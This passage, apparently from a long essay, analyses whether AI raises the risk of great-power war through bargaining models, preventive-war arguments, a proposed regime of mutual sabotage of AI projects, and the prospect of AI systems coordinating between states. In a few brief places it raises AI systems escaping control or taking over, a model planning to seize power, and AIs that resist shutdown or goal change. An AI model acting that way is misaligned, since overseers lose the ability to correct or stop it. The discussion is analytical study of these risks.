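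Deterrence may not work at all in the race for AI itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of such a race could not retaliate. A loser with working nuclear weapons could retaliate, which is another reason the safety of submarines matters.

### Trade and the chip supply

War between trading partners damages business on both sides, and a country that can buy oil has less reason to conquer an oilfield. *How likely is World War III?* (Clare, 2022) lists globalisation alongside nuclear deterrence as a reason to think the long peace is more than luck.

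War was already becoming less frequent before nuclear weapons existed. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Is War Declining?* reports that wars among industrialising countries between 1815 and 1914 were about a third as frequent as in previous centuries. Austria and Prussia saw a similar drop, though neither was a democracy. This fits the idea that commerce and industry made peace more rewarding, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

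Braumoeller pointed to a 2015 study in which Skyler Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha treated relations between states as networks. They found that trade, shared institutions and democracy together reduce conflict, with democracy contributing the least. Because each of the three encourages the others, Braumoeller wasn't sure anyone should try to separate their effects.

Governments increasingly use trade as a weapon. China has steadily tightened controls on its exports of critical materials since 2020, and SIPRI reports that several of the largest arms companies call such restrictions a major risk. States and companies are responding by finding other suppliers, which is slow and expensive. This makes them less vulnerable to blackmail, but it also reduces what they would lose in a war.

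AI has made dependence on Taiwan's chip factories especially important. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A war over Taiwan would probably stop production for everyone, which gives both Washington and Beijing a reason to be careful. But the prospect of losing a supplier deters only the countries that can still buy from it. Export limits are pushing China towards its own chips, so it has less to lose if the Taiwanese factories stop, while America has more to lose as its AI industry grows. If AI also helps countries make more of what they now import, trade in general may become a weaker restraint on war.

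### Democracy and machines that replace soldiers

Wars raise voters' taxes and kill their children, so leaders who need their votes should be slower to fight. The evidence that democracies rarely fight each other is strong, and Braumoeller accepted it, but he noted that it is strongest for the period after 1945. In those years nearly all democracies were on the same side of the Cold War, and their alliance may explain the peace between them better than their elections do. The Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers after Napoleon's defeat, kept the peace for most of 50 years even though its members were monarchs trying to stamp out revolution.

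Democracy has recently lost ground in some places, including parts of Asia and Oceania, where SIPRI says domestic instability has often weakened it. Kempkey and colleagues cite research showing that dictatorships built around one person are more likely to start militarised disputes, and they worry that AI surveillance and censorship will help such regimes survive.

Machines could also weaken the restraint within democracies. If robots do the fighting, voters have less reason to object to a war, and a dictator has less reason to fear that soldiers will refuse to fight it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that cheap drones already let a foreign power back a client with a fraction of the usual troops and equipment. So far, though, machines have added to armies more than they have replaced soldiers. Russia and Ukraine both use drones extensively, and their war is by far the deadliest in the world.

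Machines may make it easier for states to use force, but they may also make it easier to absorb an attack without escalating, because losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

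### The norm against conquest

For much of history a state could take land by force and expect its neighbours to accept the new border. Since 1945 most governments have refused to recognise such gains, which makes conquest less rewarding. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculated in *The Internationalists* (2017) that an average state could expect to suffer a conquest about once in a human lifetime before 1948, and once or twice in a thousand years after that.

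The rule against conquest may deserve less credit for the peace since 1945 than it seems to, since nuclear weapons, American power and the end of empires came at about the same time and could also explain it. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that norms, laws and institutions have changed how governments talk about war more than whether they fight. For example, a state that wants its neighbour's land can call an invasion self-defence or sponsor a separatist movement.

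The rule also depends on other states' willingness to punish those who break it, which is in doubt. SIPRI describes it as under severe strain, citing annexations and occupations in Ukraine, the Middle East and the South China Sea. The Lieber Institute's *War Reloaded* links the erosion of international norms to a resurgence of armed conflict between states.

AI could make conquest either more or less rewarding. Suppose it makes a country's economy grow by 10% a year. Seizing a province that adds 5% to national output would then be worth about six months of growth, compared with about two and a half years at a growth rate of 2%. The government would have much better options than invading its neighbours. Software is also easier to copy or steal than to seize by force.

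Modern economies are hard to loot because so much of their wealth depends on skilled people, who can flee or refuse to work for an occupier. An invader whose machines do the work would need only the land, minerals and power stations, and AI surveillance could make it easier to control the people who stayed. Whether AI makes conquest more rewarding therefore depends on what limits production once AI is widespread. If the limit is knowledge, invaders will gain less from conquest than they do now. If it is energy and raw materials, some territory will become more tempting, although a chip factory would still be of little value to an invader because its defenders could so easily wreck it.

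### International orders and rival AI blocs

Braumoeller found large differences between groups of states but no steady decline in war. He thought international orders explained these differences better than human progress did. He defined an order as a security arrangement that includes at least one major power and rests on principles that could in theory apply to everyone. His examples include the Concert of Europe, the Western liberal order and the Soviet communist order.

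Members of the same order fight each other less, even in the Soviet order, which kept the peace by threatening force. States in rival orders start conflicts with each other more often. States outside any order generally experience the most conflict.

He was unsure why rival orders fight more. He had assumed that forming two groups creates hostility between them, but in his research group's computer simulations, forming separate hierarchies did not by itself increase conflict. He suggested that states may instead form blocs because the world has become more dangerous. The rules for joining may also contribute. If one bloc admits only liberal democracies and the other favours communist governments, each bloc makes its members less like the states on the other side.

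The Western order is now weakening from within. SIPRI reports that the United States is no longer willing to sustain the multilateral system and that China and the European Union are unwilling or unable to take over. Personnel in international peace operations fell from 152,803 at the end of 2016 to 78,633 at the end of 2025.

If the world divides into an American and a Chinese AI bloc, each with its own chips, models and rules, Braumoeller's findings suggest that war within each bloc should become rarer, while conflict between the blocs should be more common than under a single shared order. War within a bloc should be especially rare if members depend on the leader for the systems that run their economies and armies, though some members might stay only because leaving would do them too much harm.

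But a single shared order may not be available. Two blocs could be safer than a world in which neither power organises other states. And if danger creates blocs, a campaign to prevent them from forming would not address the cause. It might do more good to keep the conditions of membership modest, so that a country can buy one side's AI without adopting its politics or its enemies.

The Cold War gives some reason for hope, because the superpowers leading its two hostile orders never fought a direct war. Braumoeller had what he called a hunch that, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the superpowers had built a thin order of their own by working to make their behaviour more predictable to each other.

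### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

The superpowers fought through other countries rather than directly, and rival AI blocs might do the same. Kempkey and colleagues examine whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving weaker states could bring great powers into direct conflict as AI advances. They break the danger into four stages: a smaller war has to break out, great powers have to back opposite sides, their involvement has to create pressure to escalate, and efforts to calm the situation have to fail.

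Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War produced no war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which seems to count against the view that proxy wars risk escalating into war between great powers. Those who hold this view reply that the risk was high and that governments managed it, sometimes only barely. They cite the false alarms and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41% of those cases, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

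Kempkey and colleagues credit the outcome partly to communication channels that the superpowers had developed over decades of crises, and to leaders having hours to make decisions. It also helped that patrons could keep some distance from the forces they backed, and that both sides recognised certain nuclear red lines. AI could weaken several of these safeguards. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship for a local target. Sharing intelligence more closely would tie patrons more tightly to their clients. Fake videos could cause confusion in a crisis, and automated systems might act before diplomats had spoken.

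Smaller wars may also change what great powers consider acceptable. If armies use autonomous weapons or AI-generated disinformation in conflicts where no clear rules apply, other states may come to see these practices as normal. Armies also test new technology in these wars. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and foreign militaries that see these results want similar systems. Kempkey and colleagues are less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and technology that favours defenders tends to discourage war.

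Their count of zero escalations depends on leaving out Korea, which they describe as a civil conflict that drew in Chinese and American forces, not as a great-power war. If China counts as a great power, one proxy war has already escalated into a great-power war. Even a true zero could be partly luck, like the long peace itself. If each of forty proxy wars had a 7% chance of setting the superpowers against each other, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did.

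Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to make escalation from proxy wars more common, though they say the increase may be small. A small change could still matter, because the probabilities at each stage multiply. Suppose great powers back opposite sides in half of all smaller wars, a fifth of those wars create serious pressure to escalate, and governments defuse 95% of those crises. One smaller war in 200 would then lead to a great-power war. If shorter decision times cut the success rate from 95% to 90%, that risk would double to one in 100.

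## What theories of war imply about fast-growing AI

Statistics and history give little guidance on what governments would do if one of them began to pull far ahead in AI. Theories of war try to explain why two governments sometimes fight even though both would lose by it. Political scientists developed the main explanations before governments talked about superintelligence, so these theories help show how much of the problem AI would add.

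### Why there is usually a better deal than war

The political scientist James Fearon set out the modern form of the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and wealth in a war, whoever wins, so both would do better to agree beforehand on something close to the outcome they expect than to fight.

Suppose countries A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b, so A expects p − a from war and B expects 1 − p − b. If they instead divide the prize peacefully and A gets a share x, A prefers this to war when x is more than p − a. B gets 1 − x, which is better than war when x is less than p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both countries than fighting.

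This is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the prize, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize to war. A change in the balance of power moves the range without closing it. If A's chance rises to 85%, A can demand at least 0.75, but B still does better by conceding that much than by fighting. So even a very unequal world could be peaceful, though weak states might fare badly in it.

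Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who act irrationally and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses, though he thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice. His theory therefore covers only the ways a war could start even if every leader were rational and shared in the losses.

Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. The absence of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose a war that harms both of them. In the security dilemma, one state's arms build-up may frighten its neighbour, but that fear alone doesn't explain why the two can't settle.

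Fearon found three explanations that do answer the question. Governments may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break the deal. Or the prize may be impossible to divide. He doubted that the last often prevents a deal, since states can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took this doubt further. If one side had a 60% chance of winning an indivisible prize through war, the two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the lottery might fight anyway, which is a commitment problem.

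The leading country in AI can share much of what makes its position valuable, including income, access to the best models and guarantees of security, even though leadership itself may look indivisible because only one country can be first. By Powell's argument, the difficulty is that other countries can't be sure the leader would keep sharing once nobody could force it to.

### Capabilities that a state cannot afford to show

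Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1 to each of them. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and war costs each 0.1, each expects to get 0.6 from fighting. No division gives both that much. Such disagreements about who would win may be common with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

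States could avoid wars caused by secret capabilities by disclosing them, if disclosure were safe and believable. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, which the winner of a war would take, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has a secret AI system able to shut down B's air defences. A would win a war 80% of the time with the system and 50% without it. A would therefore accept an offer of 0.7 in either case, but would accept 0.4 only if it didn't have the system. Offering 0.7 leaves B with 0.3. Offering 0.4 leaves B with 0.6 if A accepts and a war worth 0.1 to B if A refuses, an average of 0.5. B therefore makes the low offer, knowingly accepting a 20% chance of war. It would do the same as long as it put the chance that the system exists below 60%.

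If A has the system, it could avoid the war by demonstrating it, but B would then look for the weakness the system exploits and repair it. A missile is just as dangerous after a military parade, whereas a method of breaking into a network may be useless the day after its owner shows it to anyone. A could instead announce that the system exists without demonstrating it, but A would make the same announcement if it had no such system.

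AI could also reduce uncertainty. Better analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages would bring the two sides' estimates closer together, and AI advisers might be less prone than people to wishful thinking. No one yet knows whether AI will be better at finding military secrets or at keeping them, and the answer may vary by weapon.

Even perfect information would not prevent every war. Powell argues that Britain fought Germany in 1939 after learning more about Hitler, not because it still misunderstood him. Concessions seemed worth trying while his aims were unclear, but once his aims became clearer, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, could see no way of accommodating them. Powell also cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, even though each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength after a few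 years of fighting.

Better forecasts could make war more likely between two states whose main source of conflict is a future shift in power, because a government that doesn't see the shift coming has no reason to attack before it happens.

### Knowing one's own interests

Governments may also be unsure what winning would be worth to them. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies a confrontation in which two parties keep escalating until one backs down or a disaster happens at a point that neither can predict. The party that backs down first gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its own benefit from prevailing, and both get nothing if there is a disaster. Each party has only a private estimate of its own benefit, and the two benefits are unrelated.

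Sorokin and Winter prove that if both parties come to know their own benefits more accurately, without becoming more optimistic on average, peace becomes more likely and each party is better off on average. In one example, where the benefit can be anything from 0 to 10, the chance that someone backs down in time rises from 28.6% if neither party knows its own benefit to 53.3% if both know it exactly. Parties that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer, while those that learn they have little to gain back down sooner. The second effect is stronger because it takes only one party to end the confrontation.

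Higher stakes make peace less likely. If both parties know that winning is worth an extra θ, the chance of peace is 2/(2 + θ), which is 67% when θ is 1, about 17% when θ is 10 and about 2% when θ is 100. An AI adviser would make peace more likely if it helped two governments see their interests more accurately, but less likely if it convinced both that leadership in AI was worth far more than they had thought.

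Self-knowledge helps less reliably when only one party gains it. If the two start out equally well informed, a small improvement for one helps about half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out unequally informed, an improvement for one can make peace less likely. For example, when a party that knows almost nothing about its own benefit faces a fully informed opponent, peace is nearly certain because the ignorant party backs down almost at once. Teaching that party a little about its own benefit makes it more stubborn.

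Sorokin and Winter also find that changing how quickly escalation leads to disaster has no effect on the chance of peace, because the parties adjust. If the early stages become safer, they escalate further. Hotlines and better early warning may still help in other ways, such as by making a disaster less destructive, but making brinkmanship safer does not necessarily prevent disasters.

These results apply poorly to the most important uncertainty about AI, which is whether superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. Sorokin and Winter assume that what one party learns about its own benefit reveals nothing about the other's. But any decisive advantage would presumably go to whichever country built superintelligence first, so evidence that convinced the United States ought to convince China too. The parties in the model also can't make offers or divide the prize, as diplomats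 often do.

### A shift in power, worked in numbers

Powell showed how bargaining can fail even when both governments know everything about each other. Suppose the prize now pays 1 in every period, like the yearly income from a province, and that both sides value a payment next period at 0.9 of a payment now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the province for good. (Powell himself has war destroy a fraction of the prize, but a fixed cost makes the sums easier.)

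The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it. Next period its chance of winning will fall to 0.2. The rising state could then get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 3 for the declining state, worth 2.7 today. Even if the rising state hands over all of this period's income, waiting is worth at most 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to the declining state, so it attacks.

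The rising state gets only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from a war today, so both states would do better under an enforceable deal that gave the declining state between 5 and 7. The rising state would sign such a deal now, but next period it would have good reason to break it, and the declining state knows this.

If the shift is smaller and the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the rising state can later get just 4 by fighting and can therefore credibly leave the other side 6. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 5.4 = 6.4 to the declining state, so the two can settle peacefully. With these numbers, the declining state prefers to fight if its chance will fall below about 0.34.

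The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 takes several periods, the rising state has more time to buy off its rival. The table shows how much waiting is worth to the rival if the rising state hands over all the income until the shift is complete, which is the most it can offer. Fighting at the start is worth 5 to the rival in every case.

| Periods taken to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 | Most that waiting can be worth | Declining state's choice |
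|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | Fight |
| 2 | 4.3 | Fight |
| 3 | 4.9 | Fight |
| 4 | 5.4 | Settle |

If a period is a year, the same change in relative power leads to war when it takes three years but not when it takes four. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. This gives a precise meaning to the worry that AI could compress decades of change into a few years.

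The same logic applies when a concession itself shifts power, as when Britain and France let Hitler take the Czech borderlands in 1938. Similarly, a country that sells advanced chips to a rival as part of a bargain may face a stronger rival in the next round of talks. A first-strike advantage can also undo a deal, because each side then has reason to break it before the other does.

Powell describes how a state may go to war even without a shift in power, because it decides that removing a threat once is cheaper than deterring it forever. In the example, spending 0.3 a period on deterrence would cost 3 in total, three times as much as the war. A government could see a permanent AI race the same way if it expected victory in a war to end the race.

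### When a decisive advantage would make war worthwhile

A decisive advantage is the extreme case of a power shift. The rising state would be certain to win at almost no cost, so it could demand everything. In the example, the declining state could then expect at most 1 from waiting (the income from the current period) and 6 minus the cost of the war from fighting now. It would therefore fight unless war cost it more than 5, or half of everything at stake.

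The cost of war is a much better safeguard against an ordinary shift in power than against one that gives a state a decisive advantage. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 but a later war would still hurt both sides, a war cost of about 1.7 to each side is enough to keep the peace. A decisive advantage removes much of this protection because the leader would no longer fear the cost of a later war.

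A full nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of what most governments care about, so the danger depends on whether a more limited attack could stop a rival's AI programme. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a government might believe that it could do this by striking data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and that the war would stay limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader.

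Some researchers see only three ways the United States could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war with its rivals, and each weakens the argument for racing. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but a rival could notice the electricity use, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

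Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America should race because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war as the lead grew.

There are also good reasons to expect no such war. Both sides have nuclear weapons, and the same paper notes that an attack might fail to eliminate the programme and that spies might make any lead short-lived. It also reports that Fearon himself doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because countermeasures would be so hard to overcome. As evidence that a state might still take the risk, it cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. According to the paper, an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly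 improving itself at an accelerating rate.

Experts differ widely on how likely AI is to lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who wrote the article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, at the low one.

Timing is a problem for predictions of preventive war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. But a sudden leap would give rivals little warning, so a preventive war needs a shift that is too fast to match and still visible early enough to stop. Such a window may exist, especially if data centres take years to build, but it is narrower than warnings about a race usually imply.

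Governments sometimes attack to prevent a rival from gaining a dangerous technology. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, although that period would have been dangerous under a simple version of Powell's model.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

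In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of preventive attack as a source of stability. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under it, no state would make a bid for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres.

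If it worked, this would remove the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. The declining state would not need to trust its rival's promises because it could stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is a much milder punishment. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and the loss of its AI project at −10. Trying for dominance is then worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least 91% of the time. If the punishment were nuclear retaliation, valued at −1,000, a 9% chance of it would be enough to deter the state. A threat of sabotage therefore has to be very reliable, and remain so each time the rival rebuilds. Threatening a wider war would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also bring back the danger that the scheme is meant to control.

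According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could successfully sabotage AI projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the proposal for mutual sabotage in their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

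Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Companies train larger models all the time, so allowing sabotage of any impressive project would make attacks routine, while requiring clear proof might delay action until it was too late. The proposal is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments may do anyway than as a way to keep them calm.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

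*Demonstrating Restraint* uses signalling games to work out when rivals would believe a leading state's promise not to abuse its lead. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first sends a costly signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If it doesn't start one, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to crush the rival. An aggressive leader gains V from doing so, while a restrained one gains nothing.

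The leader cannot show good faith by paying a large sum at the outset. Such a payment works in many signalling games because only a sincere party would make it, but here an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, so it will pay whatever the restrained one pays. A series of later payments fails for the same reason if the leader owes them regardless of how it behaves.

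A penalty, such as damage to reputation or the loss of a refundable deposit, can keep the peace if it falls only on a leader that breaks its promise. In the basic game, the penalty must be at least as large as V, the value of dominance. If dominance is worth 50 and the penalty is 40, an aggressive leader still gains 10 by breaking its promise. If the penalty is 50 or more, even an aggressive leader has no reason to break it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces.

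It is hard to find a penalty large enough to deter a country from breaking its promises. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. Losing a sum that seems enormous today might also seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

One suggestion is to keep many of America's AI chips in another country. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The host would need to act before American forces could seize the chips. The American government is also very unlikely to accept this arrangement now.

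A restrained leading state might also turn aggressive after a change of government, before it gains its advantage. Its rival will hold back only if the probability of this is no more than the harm the rival would suffer from war (c) divided by the harm it would suffer from being crushed. If war would do the rival a fifth as much harm as being crushed, it will fight when the probability is above 20%. One election could plausibly change the rival's estimate by that much.

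Under the same rule, a rival's uncertainty about the technology helps the leader. If the rival sees a 30% chance that the leader will turn aggressive but only a 50% chance that the leader will ever gain a decisive advantage, the combined risk is 15%, which is below the threshold.

### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. People who think a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind instead, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

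With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This very low threshold supports their view that an agreement could survive imperfect verification, but it is low because they assign a value of only 2 to racing alone. They expect the winner of a race to face a preventive war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controls the system.

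A government that took these dangers less seriously would place a higher value on racing alone. If it valued racing alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it was worth holding back itself. At a value above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the government trusted its rival.

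Katzke and Futerman give another example that is less encouraging than their table. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will build, because building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% confident that China would do so too. In one of the paper's cases, then, 11% confidence is enough, while the other requires more than 90%. The argument for cooperation depends heavily on which case is closer to how governments think.

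Beliefs about the rival matter in either case, and mistaken ones can cause a race that neither side wanted. In a trust dilemma, a false report that the other side has started racing is a good enough reason to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not clearly behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence, and it quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing. It adds that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

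### How much of this is new

These models don't depend on AI, and Powell's declining state could be any state in history whose neighbour was growing stronger. The idea that such shifts lead to war goes back at least to Thucydides, who wrote about Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war as familiar dangers from earlier arms races. If the problem with AI is distinctive, it must be because AI makes power shift faster, keeps more of it secret or raises the stakes.

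The argument from speed has the strongest theoretical support, because a shift in power that states could manage peacefully over four periods leads to war over three. Economic growth usually changes the balance between great powers over decades, which leaves plenty of time for concessions. But technology has sometimes shifted power suddenly, as the atomic bomb did in a single summer. AI may not change military power as quickly as it improves on tests, because armies still have to build weapons and learn to use them.

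States can hide some parts of their AI programmes more easily than others. Satellites can't detect algorithms, and a government may not fully understand its own systems. But the largest AI projects currently need huge data centres, which Katzke and Futerman think a rival could easily see. They acknowledge that this would change if better methods let developers train powerful systems with much less computing power, or spread the training across many sites.

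AI might differ most from earlier technologies in its stakes, because the winner might keep its advantage permanently. States usually keep promises partly because they will need each other again, but a permanently dominant state would not need the others. A temporary lead is much less dangerous. Suppose the leader in the worked example takes everything while it is ahead, and then the old balance returns and the declining state gets 6 of the 10. If the lead lasts two periods, waiting is worth about 5.4 to the declining state, which is better than fighting. If it lasts three, waiting is worth slightly less than 5 and the declining state attacks. The length of a lead may therefore give governments more reason to fight than its size, and nobody can currently predict how long a lead in AI would last.

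*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls only one danger new, which is loss of control. No earlier arms race could end with the weapons taking over from both sides. In bargaining terms, this danger should make agreement easier, because it adds to what both states lose by racing and so widens the range of deals they prefer to racing. But this holds only if they believe in the danger. A government that expects to control its AI will see a cautious rival as a chance to get ahead, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that even officials who acknowledge a double-digit percentage risk of losing control might prefer that risk to falling behind.

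An enforceable agreement would solve the commitment problem whether or not states believed in the danger, and some researchers hope AI systems could eventually enforce one.

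## The argument that AI systems will do the coordinating

Proponents hope that states will delegate coordination to AI systems. Governments already use AI to sort intelligence and pick out targets, and they will use it for more as it improves. The argument is that capable systems will become better than people at finding deals, checking that each side keeps them, and enforcing them, and that leaders will come to trust these systems as they see them work. If all that happens, AI systems will do most of the work of keeping the peace, and people today have less reason to treat AI as a special danger to it.

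Few people would dispute the argument's first step. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Scale AI already markets a military model, Defense Llama, whose training data include the laws of war. But a government that lets software sort drone footage may still refuse to let it negotiate a border. For AI to do the coordinating, the systems would have to be good enough, leaders would have to trust them, and both would have to happen before a serious crisis. Someone who gives each of these three conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance.

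### Whose problem a future war would be

Christiano's version is mainly about who will have to deal with the risk. He told Filan in 2021 that changes that once took hundreds of years may come to take a couple of years. If a nuclear war broke out in such a world, he said, people would feel that their crazy AI had started it. For the AI systems, it would be one of many coordination problems they had faced over the equivalent of generations of change. He didn't say such wars would be unlikely, and he thought things would go well only if some AI systems looked out for human interests throughout the transition.

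In 2023 he told Patel in more detail that he expected a long period of military competition, with AI systems fighting on behalf of states, before war became rare. He said this was not the best world imaginable, but its attraction was that people could adopt the technology without first deciding how to govern the world or whether to hand it over to machines. He thought humans would naturally want several generations to make those decisions.

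The long period could be short in calendar time, because AI systems would think so fast. The risk of war during it would depend heavily on whether that risk builds up with calendar time or with how much the world changes. Suppose the chance of a systemic war is 2% in an ordinary year, as Braumoeller's count implies, and AI packs a century of change into five years. The chance of such a war in those five years is about 10% if risk depends on calendar time, but about 87% if it depends on the amount of change. In the second case, AI diplomats would have to make each year's worth of change 20 times safer to keep the risk per calendar year where it is now.

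### Advisers that both sides believe

The researcher Carl Shulman discussed how leaders would come to trust AI in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he expects capable systems to improve judgment on questions that experts now argue about endlessly, such as what another government intends. The leaders of China and the United States could each use a system that political allies had built or at least checked, without having to persuade the public to believe it.

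Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI that read all the reports could have warned the national leadership, and a local official who followed its advice would have had some protection from blame. AI might help in a similar way before a war. A president whose generals promise a quick victory could get a second assessment from an AI, which would have no career reason to play down the risks.

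Shulman imagines two hostile governments each training a model to predict events accurately, then using interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings, to find out what the model represents as true. He expects the models' answers to match, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. If both governments had expected to win a war, they could then discover that one of them was wrong.

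War is a difficult subject for this method, though. Shulman points out that anyone forecasting large events has only one history to learn from, and that training a model on the outcome of one event reveals information about the outcomes of others. The list Clauset used contains only 95 interstate wars over 180 years. The two governments would also give their models different secret information, so the forecasts could differ even if both models were honest.

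Governments may find it easier to agree on the dangers of AI itself. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman said that if there were a 10% risk of catastrophe, governments would clearly gain by spending a year or more, instead of a few months, on the most dangerous stretch of AI development. If researchers could show that a model was planning to seize power, each government would have reason to slow down and to expect its rival to do the same. It wouldn't need to know the rival's intentions, because it could see that the rival faced the same danger.

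He also warned that as safety measures brought the apparent risk down to 1% or 0.1%, governments might treat it as zero and start racing again.

### Cheaper bargains

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids much of that but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working for its owners. Dai suggested that two AIs might avoid both problems by creating a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

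Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), where he suggested that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes by how much an AI values them. In the simplest case, a merger of AIs with utility functions U₁ and U₂ would maximize wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where w is a number between 0 and 1. Once the merged system exists, neither side can break the agreement. The two sides would still have to agree on w, so all their bargaining would be over its value.

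Dai noted that an AI seemingly can't merge with another if only one of them lets people shut it down or change its goals. Most governments will want an AI they can control. But if a government can reprogram its AI at any time, the AI's promises are no more reliable than the government's.

In *The fact that AIs will be able to coordinate well*, Matthew Barnett, another researcher, objects that current AIs can't merge at all and that their ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually. A respondent accepts this but notes that gradual growth could still lead to many AIs acting as one.

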